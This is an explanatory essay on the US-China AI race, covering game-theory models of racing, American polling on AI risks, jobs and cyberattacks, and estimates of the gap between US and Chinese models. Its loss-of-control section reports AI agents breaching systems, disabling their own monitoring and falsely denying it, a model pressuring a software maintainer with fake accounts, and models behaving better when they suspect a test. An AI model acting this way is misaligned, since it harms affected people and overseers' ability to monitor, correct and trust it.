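A supporter of racing can reply that safety researchers need advanced models to study, so slowing AI also slows safety work. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer with a simple model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which AI is safe as long as its capabilities stay below the level its developer knows how to handle. Researchers can test whether a model is near that level, but the test helps only if the developer can stop, and a developer in a race may not be able to. If a race doubled the speed of progress, researchers would have half as long to study each generation of models before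 the next.

In this argument, racing alone has a lower payoff because a small lead may not be enough to dominate anyone. A country might need to be 15 steps ahead, which would be hard if its rival could steal its models or sabotage its data centers.

The first change in the table makes a race worse, but a state still gets more by racing, whether its rival races (1 instead of 0) or holds back (4 instead of 3). Evidence that a race would be dangerous therefore does not by itself show that a selfish state should stay out of it. In the last row, a state should hold back if it thinks the probability that its rival will do so is above one third, which is three times the threshold under Katzke and Futerman's numbers. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that only the order of the payoffs matters, but a government deciding whether to trust its rival enough to hold back would also need to know their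 size.

They take no position on what a state should do if its rival is certain to race. If a race between the two was likely to end in human extinction, its payoff might be far below zero, and a state would do better to hold back and let its rival win. Game theorists call this situation chicken, after the contest in which two drivers head toward each other and the one who swerves loses. The comparison is not reassuring, because each driver gains by convincing the other that he will never swerve.

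Other analysts reached different results by choosing different payoffs. Lisa Abraham, Joshua Kavner and Alvin Moon of RAND modeled the race as a prisoner's dilemma in 2025 and concluded that incentives would favor faster development until states found ways to coordinate. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a later RAND paper, found that adding the cumulative risks of misuse, misalignment and proliferation could create conditions for cooperation. Analysts can use game theory to work out what follows from a government's beliefs about AI, but not to test whether those beliefs are true.

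### How competitors cut corners

In these games a state either races or does not, but in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) competitors choose how much safety to give up.

In their model, n teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely. Each team also chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is c − s, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster that harms everyone.

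A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. When e is 0, the team does not mind who wins, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The number μ measures how much skill matters compared with taking risks, so a team gains little from taking risks when μ is large.

Suppose none of the n teams knows how capable any team is, including itself. All the teams choose the same safety level, s, and each wins with probability 1/n. Now one team considers lowering its safety by a tiny amount, ε.

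Its chance of winning rises by about ε/μ. Winning is worth s to the team, and letting a rival win is worth s(1 − e), so the difference is se. Cutting corners therefore gains it about se × ε/μ. But the team would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and in those cases its AI is now more likely to fail, which costs it ε/n. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

se/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(ne)

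If this comes to more than 1, every team chooses complete safety.

With μ = 1 and e = 1, teams choose a safety level of 0.5 when two are racing, 0.33 when three are and 0.2 when five are. The chance of disaster is 50 percent with two teams, 67 percent with three and 80 percent with five.

The case of two teams shows how this happens. If both took every precaution, each would win half the time and nothing would go wrong, so each could expect a payoff of 0.5. If one team cut its safety to 0.9, it would win 59.5 percent of the time and expect about 0.54, while the other's expected payoff would fall to about 0.41. The careful team would then cut its own safety. By the time both reach 0.5 and neither can gain by cutting further, each still wins half the time but expects a payoff of only 0.25.

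Less hostility would help a great deal. With an enmity of 0.5, the two teams would choose complete safety. Having fewer teams also helps, but combining American companies into one national project could still raise the risk if it made the remaining competitors more hostile. If six companies compete with an enmity of 0.3, the formula gives a 44 percent chance of disaster. If they merged into two national projects with an enmity of 1, the chance would rise to 50 percent.

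### What competitors know about each other

One might expect teams to be more careful if they knew where they stood, but Armstrong and colleagues found the opposite. Their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | μ | e | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 67% | 75% | 75% |
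| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

A team that knows only its own capability takes more risks if it is weak, since it is unlikely to win otherwise. When teams also know each other's capabilities, the danger depends on how close the top two are. A leader that is barely ahead has to cut its safety almost to nothing to stay there. The danger is lowest in this model when teams don't know any team's capability, including their own, because no team knows that it is weak or that a rival is close behind.

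Governments could not choose complete ignorance, because companies publish results and anyone can test a released model. The more useful comparison is between the last two columns of the table, which shows that either can be worse. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) studies this question with a later model. In that model, states that learn the gap is wide compete less, while states that learn they are close cut safety drastically. Public information is usually less risky than private information. Races are also usually more dangerous when a small lead greatly increases the chance of victory, so the belief that a few months will decide everything may itself add to the danger.

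The kind of information states have also matters. The 2013 model concerns knowledge of a rival's capabilities. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) considers whether one competitor can see that another has stopped. It begins with remarks at the World Economic Forum in January 2026, where Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind both favored a pause if everyone else paused too. Amodei added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get.

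In their model, two companies, which could also represent countries, keep advancing a technology until each decides to stop for good. The more advanced the technology, the greater the chance of a disaster that ruins both, and this danger ends only when both have stopped. If each can immediately see when the other stops, they do not race forever. Once the technology is dangerous enough, each company knows that if it stops, its rival will see this and want to stop too.

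If companies are slow to learn that a rival has stopped, each would rather stop second, because the first to stop falls behind until the other notices. When detection is slow enough, both may race until disaster is certain. Companies also race to disaster whenever each thinks its rival is probably the kind that never stops, even if both are willing to stop.

Outside evaluators like those Amodei proposes could therefore make a slowdown easier to sustain by quickly confirming that it is real. But faster detection can also have a drawback, because each side loses less by waiting for the other to go first. And if the evaluators revealed how closely matched the companies were, they could create the pressure that Armstrong and colleagues describe. Ideally, evaluators would confirm that a company had stopped without revealing what its models could do.

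### When a clear leader can afford caution

Amodei's plan assumes that a country with a comfortable lead can be careful. Armstrong and colleagues' model partly supports this. When everyone knows every team's capability, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by enmity, or how much the runner-up hates to lose. Greater enmity therefore means that the leader needs a larger lead to reach the same safety level. With an enmity of 0.8, a lead of 0.2 allows a safety level of only 0.25, while a lead of 0.8 allows complete safety.

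This calculation treats the race as a single moment. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a 2022 paper by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, models a race that unfolds over time. Two states gradually learn about a technology, and the one behind may catch up. In each period, a state can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version it understands better, or wait. A more powerful version improves the state's chance of winning but makes a disaster for both states more likely.

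If the states are only moderately hostile, or the lagging state is too weak to have much chance, the lagging state waits. The leader can then be cautious, and the danger grows if the gap closes. If the states are very hostile and the lagging state is fairly capable, it may gamble on a technology it does not yet understand. The leader may then deploy early to end the race before its rival causes a disaster. In that case the danger falls if the gap closes, because a state that has caught up can compete without taking such a large risk.

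Stafford and colleagues compare this to a foot race. A runner who is far behind gives up, and two runners who are level near the finish may not want to risk disqualification. The runner most tempted to cheat is slightly behind, close enough to win but only by taking a shortcut.

Export controls could therefore make AI safer or more dangerous. They would make it safer if they left China too far behind to try catching up by cutting corners on safety. But if China remained six to nine months behind, with capable engineers and a new grievance, it would be more tempted to do so. Stafford and colleagues warn against using their results as a simple rule for widening or narrowing gaps, and suggest that reducing hostility may work better. In their model, more hostility never makes a disaster less likely.

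They also found that safety research can backfire. If researchers make a dangerous technology somewhat safer, states that were waiting may decide to use it. Major military powers have held back from fully autonomous weapons partly because they fear terrible mistakes. A modest improvement in safety might persuade them to deploy such weapons while the risk is still substantial. This is less of a problem between bitter enemies, who would have deployed the weapons anyway.

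*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) gives some support to the idea that people take more risks when they fall behind. In the experiment, pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. The unsafe choice brought faster progress and higher immediate payoffs, but it built up a personal risk that could reach 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. Participants chose it more often when they were behind or when their opponent had just done so, and less often when they were ahead. Their attitudes to risk mattered less than their position in the race. These findings came from exploratory analyses, and the danger fell on the person who took the risk, whereas an AI disaster could harm both sides. They still suggest that the behavior in the models can also occur in people.

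### What the models leave out

The models are more useful for showing which changes raise or lower the danger than for estimating its size, and even these results depend on simplifications. The percentages are not forecasts, because nobody has measured μ or e for the United States and China, and there may be no good way to do so.

Armstrong and colleagues assume that every precaution slows a team down, but some may help it, since customers and generals both want AI that follows instructions. In their model, the teams race only once, so they cannot learn from a small accident before a large one. They also cannot spy on each other, attack each other or negotiate, although spying and war are central to the case against racing. All teams in the model are equally hostile to each other, whereas OpenAI presumably minds losing to Anthropic less than the US government minds losing to China.

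Treating a country as one player also leaves out the competition among American companies. A government that wants to be careful may not control the companies that determine how fast AI develops.

The models also exclude the most extreme motives. Armstrong and colleagues do not consider enmity above 1, which would describe someone who would rather see a disaster than a rival's victory, and Stafford and colleagues assume that both states regard a disaster as worse than defeat. Officials who believed "Better dead than Red" would take greater risks than either model predicts. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the danger comes only from developing the technology, so terrorists cannot misuse an AI system after both companies have stopped developing it. The model also treats stopping as permanent. A real pause could end at any time, which makes it easier to agree to but harder to trust.

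### If a rival does not hold back

The most direct reply to the case against racing is that American restraint may not restrain China. President Nixon ended the American biological weapons program in 1969, but the Soviet Union secretly expanded its own, even after signing the treaty that banned such weapons. Some Soviet officials believed that the Americans had only hidden theirs, the kind of distrust Fudenberg and Koh describe. But the United States suffered no defeat as a result, and its restraint spared Americans the risks of running such a program. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a Soviet military plant and killed more than 60 people nearby. The comparison would be much less reassuring to someone who believes AI could give one country a decisive advantage, because the Soviet program offered no prospect of dominance over a nuclear power.

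Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that no country is certain to race regardless of what others do, and that when one country races, its rivals have more reason to race too. This is plausible, but it shows only that restraint makes a rival less likely to race. A government also needs to know how much less likely, and it can't learn that from the payoffs or the history. Frelinger and Mueller propose a course that depends less on knowing this. They would concentrate on making the United States better able to withstand hostile uses of AI, whoever develops it, rather than try to win the race or slow it.

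Another objection is that if careful countries slow down, a careless one will win. Rendall and colleagues accept that this could happen. They cite a 2020 survey that counted 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, including several projects run by people who dismissed safety concerns. If any one of these projects could cause a catastrophe, the least cautious project would determine everyone's risk.

How far this favors racing depends on how likely the careless rival is to succeed. Suppose the United States would have a 10 percent chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it built one, and a careless rival would have a 30 percent chance. If the United States held back and the rival had a 20 percent chance of building one, the overall chance of losing control would be 6 percent. Racing would be safer only if the rival's chance of success was above one third, and only if an American win stopped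 the rival from building its own system later. This calculation leaves out what the rival might do with a superintelligence it did control, which is the stronger reason to fear its success.

A careful country can also help its rivals be more careful. During the Cold War the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorized use of nuclear weapons, because an accidental Soviet launch would have been a disaster for Americans too. Rendall and colleagues propose sharing solutions to alignment for the same reason. Stafford and colleagues' result is a reason for some caution, since a partial solution could encourage a rival to deploy a system it had been afraid to use. A full solution would not have this drawback.

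Sarah Kreps argues for getting through the uncertain years quickly, which challenges the case against racing more directly. She and her colleagues disagree about this in their collection, which includes Miles Brundage's chapter "Unbridled AI competition invites disaster".

Both could be right about part of the problem, since a race may shorten the dangerous period while making each year of it more dangerous. Suppose ten years of slow development carry a 1 percent chance of war each year, or about 10 percent in total. Three years of racing at 4 percent a year would bring the total to about 12 percent, which is slightly worse. At 2 percent a year, the total would be only about 6 percent, and Kreps would be right. Her argument also requires the uncertainty to end when AGI arrives, but a government could learn that its rival had AGI and still not know what the rival's army could do with it. A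 race would also make it difficult to achieve the openness Kreps wants, because a country that expects a lead of a few months to be decisive has good reason to hide its progress.

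## What the public fears and how it compares with the evidence

How much a country should give up to avoid an AI race depends partly on how dangerous AI is. Trump thinks alarmists have frightened people over nothing, while supporters of a slowdown point to polls in which large majorities want one. Polls can show what people fear, but judging whether they fear too much also requires evidence about the dangers and a clear definition of "too much".

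### What "overblown" could mean

Someone who calls a fear overblown may mean that people overestimate how likely a harm is, a mistake that better evidence could correct. Or the critic may accept people's estimate of the odds but think they would sacrifice too much to avoid the harm, as when a traveler who knows that flying is safe still drives a thousand miles instead. Whether the sacrifice is a mistake depends on how large it is and how bad the harm would be. The critic may also think people fear the wrong thing, such as a robot rebellion, while criminals use AI to empty their bank accounts. In that case, people might even worry too little overall.

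Politicians rarely say which claim about AI risk they mean. *Will regulating AI let China get ahead* (Phillips, 2026) reports that Speaker Mike Johnson said in September, "You're not all going to be dead in 10 years." Someone who thinks there is a 5 percent chance that AI will cause human extinction this century could agree with him and still want strict rules.

Most polls measure how concerned people are about AI rather than how likely they think harm is, so they cannot show that people overestimate the odds. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, found that 73 percent of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Someone who puts the chance at 1 in 100 might reasonably give the same answer as someone who puts it at 1 in 2.

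A Politico poll of more than 2,000 adults that month came closer to asking for a probability. About two thirds saw at least a "moderate" chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity, as Landymore (2026) reports in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*. But people mean very different things by words like "moderate". In 1951 American intelligence analysts agreed to call an attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". When one of them, Sherman Kent, asked his colleagues what odds they had meant, their answers ranged from 20 to 80 percent.

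### How worried Americans are

Most Americans think AI is developing too fast, though the share varies by poll. In an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults in late September 2026, 64 percent held this view, and only 8 percent thought AI was developing too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). The share who said "too fast" was 76 percent among Democrats and 54 percent among Republicans. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) gives a similar overall figure for February, 63 percent. YouGov (2026) found 71 percent in early May, but a September poll of voters found only half (Gold, 2026, *The public wants a say in AI development*).

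General concern about AI has grown slowly. In June 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) asked 3,488 adults how "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" made them feel. 52 percent were more concerned than excited, up from 50 percent a year earlier, while 9 percent were more excited than concerned and 37 percent felt both equally.

Offering a middle option can change a poll's results considerably. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that 39 percent think AI does more harm than good, up from 31 percent in 2025, while 52 percent think it does equal amounts of both. Quinnipiac, which asked about people's day-to-day lives, reported no such middle group and found that 53 percent expected more harm than good. Many people who seem alarmed in one poll may seem ambivalent in another.

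The AP-NORC poll also found that about 8 in 10 adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many wanted it to protect the workforce (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). Most gave similar importance to limiting environmental harm, and slightly fewer than half did so for competing with China.

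People also worry about everyday intrusions. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that majorities expected AI to put their personal information at risk. When Quinnipiac asked people which concerned them more, 52 percent chose humans using AI to do harm and 33 percent chose AI agents doing harm on their own.

It is harder to tell how much any of this affects votes. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports that 77 percent of registered voters in a May Fox News poll thought it extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation. But a voter can call regulation urgent and still choose a candidate because of the price of groceries. Worried voters also have no obvious party to turn to. In the AP-NORC poll, 23 percent trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21 percent the Republicans, and 39 percent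 thought neither party would do a good job. Matt Levendusky, a political scientist at the Annenberg Public Policy Center, thinks either party could gain by persuading the public that it has the right approach.

### Opinion outside the United States

Americans are among the people most worried about AI. In Pew's survey of 25 countries in the first half of 2025, half of American adults were more concerned than excited about it, compared with a median of 34 percent across the countries and 16 percent in South Korea.

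That survey did not include China. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* cites a 2024 Ipsos survey in which 83 percent of Chinese respondents thought AI products and services had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39 percent of Americans. The true gap may be smaller, because Ipsos questions people online and its Chinese respondents tend to be more urban and better educated than the population as a whole. Some may also hesitate to criticize a technology their government promotes.

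People can also be optimistic about AI products and still want rules. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey of seven countries that included a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between imaginary policies whose features vary at random so that researchers can estimate how much each feature affects their choices. People in all seven countries preferred policies that put safety ahead of innovation. On average, they also preferred international to national regulation.

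### Safety against staying ahead of China

The seven-country experiment presented a tradeoff between safety and innovation, but American officials set safety against defeat by China, which sounds much worse than losing some innovation. Americans do want their country to lead. Vigers and Lall's *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* reports that 79 percent of respondents in a 2025 Gallup survey thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries.

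Fewer people feel strongly about American leadership in AI. According to Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), 43 percent called it extremely or very important in June, and another 34 percent called it somewhat important. The total of 77 percent is close to Gallup's figure. Among people aged 65 or over, 56 percent thought it extremely or very important, compared with 26 percent of those under 30.

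Several pollsters have asked people to choose between caution and speed. Fox News asked 1,001 registered voters in December 2025 (Balara, 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*). Change Research, a polling company, asked 2,702 registered voters in April 2026, and its head of product described the results in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026). In an older poll, America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling group, asked about limits on AI, raised the threat of China taking the lead, and then asked again.

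| Poll | The choice | For caution | For speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, 2025 | Keep safety and data security rules even if AI develops more slowly, or develop it as fast as possible with fewer rules | 80% | 9% |
| Fox News, December 2025 | Develop AI carefully to manage risks, or rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% | About 20% |
| Change Research, April 2026 | Have stricter rules even if the lead may pass to China, or avoid them | A majority | A minority |
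| America's New Majority Project, by mid-2024, first answer | Limit rapid AI development, or allow it | 66% | 19% |
| The same poll, after raising the threat from China | Limit AI development, or develop it as quickly as possible | 50% | 33% |

Gallup did not mention a rival country in its question. Fox News named China, but only as a reason to develop AI quickly, so voters could choose caution without accepting that China would win. Change Research stated that tradeoff explicitly, and a majority still favored stricter rules. More Republicans favored the rules than opposed them, though support was lower than among Democrats.

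The poll by America's New Majority Project offers the most direct evidence that mentioning China changes people's views on AI. After respondents heard about China, support for limits fell by 16 points and support for speed rose by 14. But no comparison group answered twice without hearing about China, so some people may have changed their answers because they guessed what the pollster wanted. Respondents also seem to have heard only one side of the argument before the second question. A fairer test would have told half of them that losing control of AI could also harm the country that wins the race.

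In that poll, 43 percent of respondents agreed that Chinese leadership in AI was a greater risk to American safety than rapid development at home, but only 33 percent wanted the fastest possible development even after considering the threat. So at least 10 percent agreed with Bessent about which danger is greater but did not choose the fastest possible development.

People's views on strict AI rules probably also depend on which country they think is ahead. In Pew's June survey, 36 percent thought China was more advanced in AI, 12 percent thought the United States was, and 33 percent were unsure. Someone who thinks China is ahead may feel that the United States has no lead to lose by adopting strict rules, or that such rules would slow it down when it needs to catch up.

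### How the alternative changes support for a pause

Support for a pause varies even more with the wording. In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute, a think tank focused on the risks of advanced AI, surveyed 1,007 likely voters about banning companies from building systems more powerful than today's until research proved them safe. In *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), the institute reports that 63 percent preferred the ban to no regulation, but only 21 percent preferred it to mandatory safety standards. Other pollsters asked about a pause on its own, including Verasight, which surveyed 1,509 adults in the summer of 2025 for *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support*.

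| Poll | What people could choose instead | Support for a pause, stop or ban |
|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Mandatory safety standards | 21% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Three other options, including slowing down | 30% |
| Politico, September 2026 | Continuing to build powerful AI for its benefits | 48% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | No regulation | 63% |
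| Verasight, July and August 2025 | Opposing a pause, or being unsure | 67% |

The Future of Life Institute (2025), which organized the 2023 call for a pause, likewise found just under two thirds in favor of stopping until developers could prove safety. The policies differ in detail, so the table isolates the effect of wording less cleanly than the AI Policy Institute's own comparison does. In that comparison, support differed by 42 points depending on the wording, so politicians could cite it to claim either that Americans want to stop AI or that they do not.

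The institute surveyed people who had signed up for online panels, which is less reliable than surveying a random sample. But on the narrower question of whether companies should meet safety requirements, its results agree with those of pollsters who have no stake in the answer. Across eight wordings, support for federal oversight ranged from 59 to 78 percent. Quinnipiac found that 86 percent favored independent safety standards even if they slowed development.

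### Jobs

Americans have become more pessimistic about AI's effect on jobs. Gallup reports that 79 percent expect AI to reduce the number of American jobs over the next ten years, up from 73 percent in 2025. Among people under 30, the figure rose from 62 to 75 percent. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, told the Associated Press that he could picture self-driving trucks running on the interstate around the clock.

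*How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (Pew, 2025) reported that in 2024, 64 percent of the public but only 39 percent of AI experts expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years. People who build or study AI do not necessarily know much about labor markets, so employment records are better evidence than their forecasts.

Early studies found that AI had little effect on workers as a whole. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard matched surveys of 25,000 Danish workers to official records and ruled out average effects larger than 1 percent on pay or hours two years after ChatGPT's release. In October 2025, economists at Yale University's Budget Lab found no discernible disruption in the mix of American occupations.

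Young people in some office jobs had more reason to worry. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen studied records from the largest American payroll company. They found that since late 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, had fallen by 13 percent relative to less exposed work. Older people in the same occupations had no similar decline. Higher interest rates and the end of a hiring boom in technology may explain part of the fall, though the economists tried to control for shocks to individual companies.

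In *Labor market impacts of AI*, published in March 2026, Anthropic's economists found no systematic rise in unemployment among the workers most exposed to AI, but some tentative signs that employers had slowed their hiring of young people. A company can stop recruiting beginners long before it dismisses anyone, so graduates may struggle to find work while the unemployment rate barely moves. Anthropic has an interest in the answer, but independent economists had already found the same pattern.

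People who thought AI had already destroyed jobs on a large scale when these economists collected their data were too pessimistic, but young people had some reason to fear for their first jobs. It is too early to judge the ten-year forecast that Gallup asked about. Models can now finish software tasks that take a skilled person a day or more, which the models in most of these studies could not do. The studies also offer Theusch little evidence about trucks.

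### Cyberattacks

In the 2025 Gallup survey, 87 percent of Americans thought it at least somewhat likely that hostile governments would use AI to attack them (Vigers and Lall, *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts*). The question covered more than hacking, but the evidence on hacking has changed fastest.

On 24 November 2026, the UK government's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents. CyberScoop (November 2026), in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, reports that the attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models, or bought access to better models from illicit resellers.

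The agency said the attacks were of a familiar kind but faster, cheaper and more persistent, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all those it had seen. But many organizations neglect it. A small hospital that has put off updating its software may have escaped attack for years because no skilled criminal thought it worth the time. If an AI agent can try to break into thousands of such places for a few dollars, the hospital loses that protection.

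Fear of AI-assisted crime therefore looks well founded, and current evidence supports the 52 percent who worry more about human misuse than about autonomous agents. People who run vulnerable systems may not be worried enough. The British findings give less support to the fear of an unstoppable cyberweapon, because known defenses still work when people use them.

### Loss of control

In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 84 percent agreed that the risk of losing control of AI is serious and that Congress should make sure somebody addresses it. The figure probably overstates how strongly people feel, since they tend to agree with statements pollsters read to them. But some evidence, as well as theory, now supports the worry.

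By 16 October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (Fortune, October 2026). The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face did little damage. Another broke into an Australian Medicare data portal in June. The government did not hear about it until September, according to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, November 2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

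*OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News, October 2026) reports two later cases in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the systems that monitored them. One agent then falsely denied having done so. OpenAI suggested that the agents may simply have been too persistent in pursuing their tasks, but said it had no satisfying explanation.

In July, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, was running a cybersecurity test when Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute had given the model internet access, and the model's cyber safeguards were switched off for the test. No harm resulted, according to the institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026).

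Investigators then replayed the scenario, telling the model that its target was a real person with no connection to the test. This did not make it attack less often, even though it often classified such an attack as harmful when asked separately. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also more often described the scenario as a test. This makes the improvement hard to interpret, because a model that behaves well only in what appears to be a test is not much safer.

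None of these incidents was a loss of control in the strict sense, because people stopped the systems. But the incidents show that capable agents sometimes ignore limits, deceive people and interfere with monitoring, even outside the artificial experiments where researchers first saw such behavior. News of an incident can also be slow to reach those affected. Australia did not learn of a breach of its own data for about three months.

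Nineteen cases are weak evidence of how often agents misbehave, because OpenAI runs an enormous number of agents and chose which cases to publish. The agents did little harm, which is reassuring about them but much less so about more capable ones, which could do more before anyone noticed. The fear that AI systems will disobey their developers is therefore not overblown, but whether people will permanently lose the ability to stop them remains unresolved.

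### Extinction

Researchers disagree so widely about the risk of extinction that almost any public view would match some of theirs. The largest survey, conducted by Katja Grace and colleagues in 2023, questioned 2,778 people who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. About 15 percent of those contacted replied. When asked for the probability that future advances in AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, the median respondent said 5 percent. The median was 10 percent when the question specifically mentioned human inability to control AI.

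People should never rate a disaster from one named cause as more likely than the same disaster from any cause, since the second includes the first. Different researchers answered the two versions of the question, but the result suggests that experts are also sensitive to wording. Their date estimates varied with wording too. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace and colleagues' paper on the survey, gives 2047 as the year by which respondents saw an even chance of machines outperforming people at every task. When respondents were asked about occupations instead of tasks, the date for machines being able to do all of them was 2116. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites the 2047 estimate.

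The averages also don't show how much the researchers disagreed. About 68 percent thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones. But between 38 and 51 percent, depending on the question, gave at least a 10 percent chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, so some must have held both views.

Severin Field's smaller survey of 111 AI experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), helps to explain the split. It found that experts tended to see AI either as a controllable tool or as an agent that people may be unable to control. Some 78 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21 percent had heard of instrumental convergence, the argument that AI systems with very different goals would all have reason to acquire resources and avoid being switched off. Many of the experts had apparently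 never considered this argument, which is different from rejecting it.

*Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023), by Ezra Karger and colleagues, describes a 2022 tournament in which AI experts and superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events, estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median estimate was 3 percent among the AI experts and 0.38 percent among the superforecasters. The two groups spent months exchanging arguments, but their estimates hardly converged.

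Karger and colleagues also surveyed the public. The median estimate for extinction from AI was 2 percent among people who answered in percentages, but about 1 in 30 million among others who answered in odds after seeing examples of rare events such as death by lightning. Most people seem to have no settled estimate, so it makes little sense to call their estimate too high.

Some poll answers are easier to defend than others. In the Politico poll, 17 percent were "almost certain" that AI could wipe out humanity. If they meant that it probably will, they were far more pessimistic than the typical researcher. The 22 percent who saw a very small risk or none agree with the superforecasters, but not with most of the researchers in Grace's survey. The evidence does not settle whether the respondents in between are too afraid.

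Even the superforecasters' figure is high enough to take seriously. A chance of 0.38 percent is about 1 in 260. In the earlier illustration, a year's delay was worthwhile if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than 1 in 8,000, so the delay would need to remove only about a thirtieth of the risk the superforecasters estimate. People who accept this figure, the lowest of these expert estimates, can therefore still favor major precautions if they think the precautions would work.

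### The pace of progress

The superforecasters were calm partly because they had low expectations of AI's abilities. In the 2022 tournament, they gave a 2.3 percent chance that an AI would win a gold medal by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

Most forecasters have continued to underestimate AI progress. *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, by the writer Benjamin Todd (24 October 2026), scored 18 months of forecasts. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it by less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the two companies reached $100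 billion in July. Todd, who was more optimistic than most, had predicted that models would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of the year, but they had reached 94 percent by September.

A forecaster who misjudged the speed of AI progress may still be right about its dangers. Faster progress could bring cures and better defenses sooner, as well as more capable weapons. But it leaves less time to train workers, repair software and learn how to control each new model, so a risk estimate that assumed slow progress is probably too low. Todd's results also make it harder to dismiss company leaders' forecasts as advertising, at least about what AI will be able to do.

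The public's complaint that AI is moving too fast fits this record. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released in March, found that a slight majority thought AI was developing faster than they had expected. Yet Gallup found in 2026 that Americans still thought AI did worse than people at every task it had also asked about in 2023, including driving a car and giving medical advice. The public has more often underestimated than overestimated how capable AI is and how quickly it is improving.

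## How far ahead the United States is, and whether China is racing

Amodei wants to use the American lead to allow more time for safety, and Bessent wants to protect that lead, so both need to know how large it is. The case for racing also assumes that China is trying to build AGI first. This assumption needs separate evidence, because a country can be a few months behind another without pursuing the same goal.

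### Estimates of the gap

Estimates from 2026 put the best Chinese models from eight months behind the best American ones to nearly level with them. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government office that evaluates frontier models, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April. CAISI (2026) found that the model performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5, which had come out eight months earlier.

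Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, calculates that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. The recent gap may differ from that average. In a separate comparison, Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, had been only four months behind the best closed ones. Chinese companies make many of the leading open-weight models. In July, CAISI (2026) judged that GLM-5.2, from the Beijing company Z.ai, was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released, though it was still behind the best American models.

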